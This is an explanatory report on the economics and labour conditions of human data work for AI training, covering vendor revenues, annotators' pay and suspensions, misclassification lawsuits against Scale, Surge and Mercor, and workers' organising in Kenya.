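Altman's prediction depends on how well AI generalises. A model that has learned maths and accounting ought to be able to do someone's taxes without a new set of rubrics for every tax rule. If models reach that point, developers will need less human data as performance rises, and eventually perhaps none. Developers also have ways to reach that point without buying data. AI can already help write practice tasks and grade the results, and Handshake is developing an automated grader called Gandalf, according to *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Researchers might also find ways for models to learn from far fewer examples.

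Vendors say they don't see this happening. Foody told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning had a "limited generalization radius", so developers needed new tests for everything they wanted a model to do well. Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, expects each generation of models to need harder tasks. Both men stand to profit if they are right. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 208 of 923 American occupations as having at least one task covered by five or more prompts in its collection of benchmarks. Much work therefore has no public test, but the count excludes developers' private tests, and AI may be able to do some tasks that have no benchmark.

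The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has less of a stake in the question, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person takes in about 200 million words or word fragments by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even ten trillion would be 50,000 times as many. He thinks each skill still needs hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics. Expertise such as an accountant's is expensive to collect, but developers can afford it, in his view, because they pay for it once and the trained model serves billions of sessions.

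Patel also writes that the demand could end if automated researchers solve the problem of models learning inefficiently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The need for expert data could then fall sharply, even if Patel is right about today's models.

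Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thinks that high-quality human data in each field will be the main bottleneck for AI if current training methods continue. Companies would have to buy data for each task they wanted to automate, and buy more whenever people changed how they did the task. Kang compares AI in this scenario to earlier technologies such as the steam engine, which changed the economy gradually. He also suggests that developers talk less about data than about data centres because heavy spending on task-by-task training undermines the promise of general intelligence they have made to investors.

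Dzieza's view is compatible with Kang's but more pessimistic about the workers. He writes that the number of people doing data work may keep rising, but that each job lasts only until a model can imitate it. He gives the example of a linguist who had steady rubric work for a year. Late in 2025, the models began finding the right papers on even the most obscure theories and languages, and the linguist's output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. The project then ended, and five months later the linguist was still out of work. The new listings were for doctors, teachers and human-resources managers.

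### What had changed by late 2026

Some of the evidence in these articles has aged. In 2023, Chen's example of a strange weakness was that GPT-4 could not pick out adjectives. In December 2025, Dzieza and Field wrote that models made obvious errors on everyday engineering work unless people supervised them closely. By August 2026, Lord was saying that software agents could work for long stretches, but that AI in retail, manufacturing and oil and gas lagged far behind. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. The best score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, was 49.1 per cent. Everyday engineering is no longer a good example of work that models generally fail at, though they still do much of it badly.

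The difference between checkable and open-ended work has lasted better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. Rubrics were meant to close that gap. If it is still growing after such heavy spending, developers have reason to buy more expert judgement, but also to ask whether rubrics are the right way to use it.

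Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now test suppliers by training models with and without their data, and blacklist those whose data doesn't help. In one kind of fraud, subcontractors carefully labelled the first 5 per cent of an order and padded out the rest.

So far, total spending has not fallen. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor took in 70 per cent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, about 91 per cent of it from developers of AI models. The head of the vendor Labelbox said in *The Data Factory*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that every leading Western developer spent over $1 billion a year on training data. The table compares these figures with OpenAI's computing costs, which come from The Decoder and court testimony reported by Quartz (2026).

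| Spending or revenue | Period | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, all developers (rough estimate) | 2025 | Over 10 billion |
| Training data, each leading Western developer (vendor's claim) | One year | Over 1 billion |
| Mercor's gross revenue | First half of 2026 | 614 million |
| Handshake's AI-training revenue, annualised | August 2026 | About 1 billion |
| OpenAI, model training | 2026, planned | 32 billion |
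| OpenAI, all computing | 2026, projected | 50 billion |

Handshake pays 60 to 70 per cent of its AI revenue to its experts, so rising sales mean more money for workers, at least there. But if OpenAI spends $1 billion on human data, that is about 3 per cent of its training budget, so on these numbers Wang's forecast has not come true. Altman's forecast has not come true either, though he set no date.

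In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that developers spent 3.1 times as much on human data as on computing in 2024, a result much closer to Wang's. Their computing figure covers only the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, not the experiments beforehand or the cost of building data centres. Their data figure is the revenue of the main vendors, not all of which comes from AI developers. They also report that data costs grew 88-fold in a year, which cannot be true of the whole market, since Scale alone had revenue of $250 million in 2022 and $870 million in 2024. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor's growth from a tiny base accounts for most of that increase.

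Older kinds of annotation continue. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise possible replies. One aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Anna was doing similar work in 2023, on far less capable products.

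Low-paid work has not disappeared either. In 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that sells practice environments, argued that cheap "sweatshop data" was over because AI now needed specialists. Milagros Miceli told TIME that the lower-paid workforce was not shrinking, and that the same people who had moderated content and labelled data were now checking the output of AI systems.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, the site whose workers had labelled ImageNet, on 30 September 2026. Krista Pawloski, who started there in 2008 and came to depend on it full time, writes in an In These Times article, *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, that Amazon had for years let competitors such as Appen, Mercor and Prolific take its business. The closure is therefore weak evidence that demand for human data is ending. But someone who tagged photographs on Mechanical Turk can't necessarily write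 legal rubrics for Mercor, so growth at one company may not much help people who lose their income at another.

High qualifications have not brought much security. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a business that offers rates of $150 an hour and more but still treats its most accomplished workers as expendable. Handshake has made some jobs steadier by employing about 800 experts full time, according to Huxiu. Mercor uses more than 35 times as many contractors each week.

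## Is the work fairly paid and needlessly secret? The dispute and the article's influence

Vendors and their critics disagree about whether annotators are treated unfairly, but they agree on many of the facts. Pay varies widely by country, projects end without notice, and contracts stop workers from talking about what they do.

Critics, including unions, labour researchers and many annotators, argue that a vendor can keep cutting pay while more people want tasks than it needs, and has little reason to prevent idle time because workers bear the cost. They also argue that people who can't name their client or share information with colleagues are in a weak position to bargain. Vendors reply that pay reflects skill and the local cost of living, that people choose the work for its flexibility, that clients need secrecy, and that nobody promised a permanent job. A Scale spokesperson called the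 feedback from workers "overwhelmingly positive" and said the company worked hard to pay them fairly, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day* (May 2025).

### Can skill and living costs explain the pay?

Remotasks' pay in Kenya fell from at least $5 an hour to at most $3 within a few years. The cost of living can explain why a task pays less in Nairobi than in Texas, but it can't explain this cut, because prices in Kenya did not fall. Mercor offered thousands of people 24 per cent less for the job they were already doing, so skill can't explain that cut either. Both cuts fit better with what former Scale employees told Dzieza, that pay depended partly on how many workers were available. Many employers set wages that way, so the argument about fairness depends on how much choice the workers have.

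Dzieza could not show how much of a customer's money reached the workers. Billy Perrigo had reported the figures for one contract in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 per Hour*, which TIME published in January 2023. Employees of the vendor Sama read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, or 11 to 16 per cent of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. Sama said the fee also had to cover its other costs.

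In August 2023, Rebecca Tan and Regine Cabato of the Washington Post reported on Remotasks in the Philippines in *Behind the AI Boom, an Army of Overseas Workers in 'Digital Sweatshops'*. Of the 36 current and former workers they interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had finished. Scale said such problems were very rare. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to talk to the reporters, but 34 out of 36 is still hard to reconcile with Scale's answer. The charge is also more serious than low pay, because neither living costs nor skill can justify withholding money that someone has already earned.

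The best figures for the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. AWU-CWA is a union of Google workers within the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity is a nonprofit that campaigns on technology and the economy. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the study on 30 September. The researchers surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour.

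| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 19% | $20.50 |
| Full-time employees | 36% | $21.00 |
| Part-time employees | 45% | $14.60 |

The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at $15 an hour. But 66 per cent spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, 26 per cent spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent said they were paid for time without tasks. Eight unpaid hours would reduce the median wage to about $11.76:

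435 / (29 + 8) = 11.76

That is above the federal minimum of $7.25 but below the minimum in many states, including the $13.75 that one worker reported for Missouri. Only 22 respondents had calculated their hourly pay with waiting time included, and about 16 of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

Workers with grievances were probably more likely to answer the survey, because the researchers tested it on union members and then recruited people through social media and worker networks. The largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale and Welocalize, and several of those interviewed rated Google products, so the results are weak evidence about the lawyers and scientists at Mercor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American data workers face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. Their evidence supports this for unpaid waiting and sudden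 suspensions, but not for pay, since $15 is five times the highest rate Kenyans reported in early 2023.

### Flexible work and unpredictable work

Many data workers want these jobs. One contractor on Google projects went back to working online after catching COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time. A mother in Pennsylvania rated content while her daughter played and napped, because she could not afford childcare. About a third of the survey's respondents had a disability. Many people told the researchers they would like to stay if pay and conditions improved.

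Some workers also thought well of their employer at first. According to *You Could Be Next*, people who joined Mercor during its 2025 recruitment drive reported better pay than elsewhere and human supervisors who could answer questions. Former managers at data companies told Dzieza that vendors often start this way to attract workers from rivals. Conditions then worsen as the vendors compete for contracts worth tens of millions of dollars from about half a dozen developers.

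Being free to work at any hour is less useful when tasks can arrive at any hour and run out quickly. "Mimi", a screenwriter and single mother, spent five weeks hearing that a Mercor project was about to start. When it did, tasks sometimes appeared at seven in the evening, just as her child came home. She and her colleagues could refuse the work, but someone else would have taken it. One colleague asked on Slack how long a batch would last, and another replied that they also wanted to know, so they could tell whether they had time to sleep.

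Workers don't have to be contractors to have flexibility. About four in five respondents to the union's survey were employees, and respondents as a whole valued remote work and flexible hours.

The argument that vendors never promised lasting work is reasonable for a project with a clear end date, but weaker when the vendor doesn't keep to the date it gave. Mercor told the 5,000 people tagging Instagram videos that the project would run to the end of 2025, then ended it in early November. Mercor may not have been able to stop Meta from changing its plans, but it could have given people some paid notice.

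### Which secrets protect the client?

Developers have good reason to hide what they are training their models to do, and a vendor that leaks may lose the contract. One Mercor agreement let people say little more than that they were providing expertise in their field to improve "models for a top AI lab". Workers were so afraid of breaking such terms that they made up their own substitutes for project code names, calling Raven "Poe" in public forums. A worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that confidentiality agreements hurt people's résumés by preventing them from describing their past work.

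Client confidentiality does not explain all the restrictions on workers' communication. When Mercor moved the Instagram taggers to the lower-paid project, it deleted the help and support channels and blocked direct messages between workers. The taggers already knew what the work was, so it is hard to see what secret this protected. The changes also made it harder for thousands of people to discuss a pay cut. American labour law generally protects employees who discuss pay with each other, but it does not cover independent contractors, so the dispute over secrecy is partly about employment status.

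Suspensions are another example. In the survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended at some point, and 88 per cent of those had gone unpaid during the suspension. Krista Pawloski, the Mechanical Turk worker, said platforms refuse to give reasons because scammers could learn from them. Scammers are a real problem for companies that sell human judgement, but stopping them does not require denying honest workers an appeal. One worker on Outlier, Scale's platform for chatbot training, was suspended for three months and received only what looked like automated replies until a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. Another worker lost access to nearly $1,000 and waited two years to get the account back.

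### The lawsuits over contractor status

Misclassification means treating workers as independent contractors when they are legally employees. In California, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, and reimbursement of business expenses, but contractors are not. Contractors also pay the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which is 7.65 per cent of wages, or about $1.57 an hour for someone earning $20.50.

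California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, known as the ABC test:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control while doing the work.
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business.
- C: the worker runs an independent business of the same kind.

A worker is an employee if the company fails any part of the test. Part B looks particularly difficult for Scale, because it sells labelled data. Part C would be difficult too, since few people who sign up to label data have an annotation business with their own clients. Scale's best argument is probably under part A, because people can choose when to log in, but that freedom would not be enough by itself.

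Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that the company attracted people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their pay, according to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025). King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, adds in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* that he accused Scale of taking regular screenshots of workers' computers, docking their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moving them to lower-paid projects without notice.

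Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, about 1.4 per cent of its 2024 revenue. The settlement covers people who did this work for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, so workers in Kenya and the Philippines get nothing. If 10,000 people shared the money equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees, equal to 50 hours' pay at the bottom of the advertised range.

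King & Siegel argue that Scale settled because the ABC test is so hard to pass. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and a settlement does not decide whether the workers were employees. The table gives the latest reported step in this case and three others.

| Defendant | Court | Filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (McKinney) | San Francisco Superior Court | December 2024 | Preliminary approval of the settlement |
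| Scale and HireArt (Agape) | San Francisco Superior Court | May 2025 | Complaint |
| Surge | San Francisco Superior Court | May 2025 | Complaint |
| Mercor (White) | Federal court, Northern District of Texas | May 2026 | Mercor's request for arbitration, June 2026 |

Chloe Agape, who was based in New York, worked for Scale as a contractor, then as an hourly employee and finally on a salary, and says the work was similar throughout. Her complaint about wages and breaks also covers her time as an employee, when, she alleges, Scale discouraged her from recording overtime. Another group of Scale contractors sued in January 2025 over psychological harm, saying they had to imagine disturbing scenes to write prompts and received no mental health support.

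Clarkson Law Firm, which brought the Surge case, makes similar claims against both companies in *AI Taskers and Trainers*, including unpaid overtime and unpaid training. Dzieza wrote in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that unpaid training and tight control over contractors had both been "systemic" in the industry when he investigated it in 2023. The union's survey gives some support to the claim about training, since 56 per cent of contractors said they were not paid for it, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees.

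The Mercor case is in Texas, where California's test does not automatically apply. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the allegation that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor says close to that number work on its platform each week. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the company wants the judge to send the case to arbitration, so that a private arbitrator decides it instead of a court. If the judge agrees, there may never be a public ruling on whether Mercor's workers are contractors.

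The US Labor Department had been investigating Scale, HireArt and the freelancing company Upwork since at least August 2024 for possible violations of federal wage law. It dropped the inquiry on 9 May 2025, the day Agape sued. Gazetteer SF links the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement on contract work. Dropping the inquiry does not mean the department found that Scale followed the law.

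Employee status would not solve everything. Part-time employees were the lowest-paid group in the union's survey. One Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. At the $14 an hour that other Telus workers reported, someone who spent ten minutes on it would effectively earn $7 an hour. Employees have a clearer right to challenge unpaid time, but someone still has to enforce that right.

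### Pressure from workers and lawmakers

Kenyan workers have tried to organise instead of waiting for the courts. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) describes the Data Labelers Association, which is campaigning for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job as the person behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to recruit members and help them tell their stories.

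The association has limited power over companies that can leave. Remotasks withdrew from Kenya in March 2024, and people there who had complained about earning $1 to $3 an hour lost that income. If pay rises in one country, companies may move tasks to another unless developers require their vendors to meet a minimum standard everywhere.

Eight members of the US Congress asked about such standards on 13 September 2023, in a letter to nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Scale. Senator Markey's office (2023) published the text. The lawmakers asked how many data workers each company had used every year since 2020, in which countries, and at what hourly rates. They also asked whether a human reviewed suspensions, how much money suspended workers had lost, whether time limits were long enough for accurate work, and how the companies protected the right to organise. Four of the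 nine companies had not answered similar questions from Dzieza earlier.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 11 October. That month TechEquity Collaborative and 23 other organisations told Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that the companies had "failed to adequately answer", but did not say which questions remained open. A UCLA Anderson Review article that discusses the lawmakers' letter noted that concern about these workers had not yet led to any new law or regulation.

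### How much influence did the article have?

The lawmakers wrote less than three months after *AI Is a Lot of Work* appeared and raised many of the same problems, but their footnotes do not cite Dzieza. They cite TIME on traumatic material, the Wall Street Journal on its effects on workers' mental health, the Washington Post on unexplained failures to pay, and Fairwork and academic research going back to 2019. The lawmakers may have read Dzieza's article, but the footnotes don't show that it prompted them, and they had plenty of other evidence.

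The lawsuits aren't clearly a result of the article either. Clarkson Law Firm says its cases began when workers contacted the firm. Dzieza noted the overlap between the Surge complaint and his findings but did not claim to have caused the suit.

There is better evidence that the article influenced journalism and public discussion. It led to radio interviews on NPR and Marketplace and a commentary from DeepLearning.AI. It was a finalist in the technology reporting category of the 2024 Online Journalism Awards, and Dzieza's two later articles were finalists together in a category for reporting on AI. The entry for the pair, Online Journalism Awards' *The invisible labor of AI*, recommends the 2023 article as the clearest description of RLHF, but that praise comes from the people who submitted the work, not the judges.
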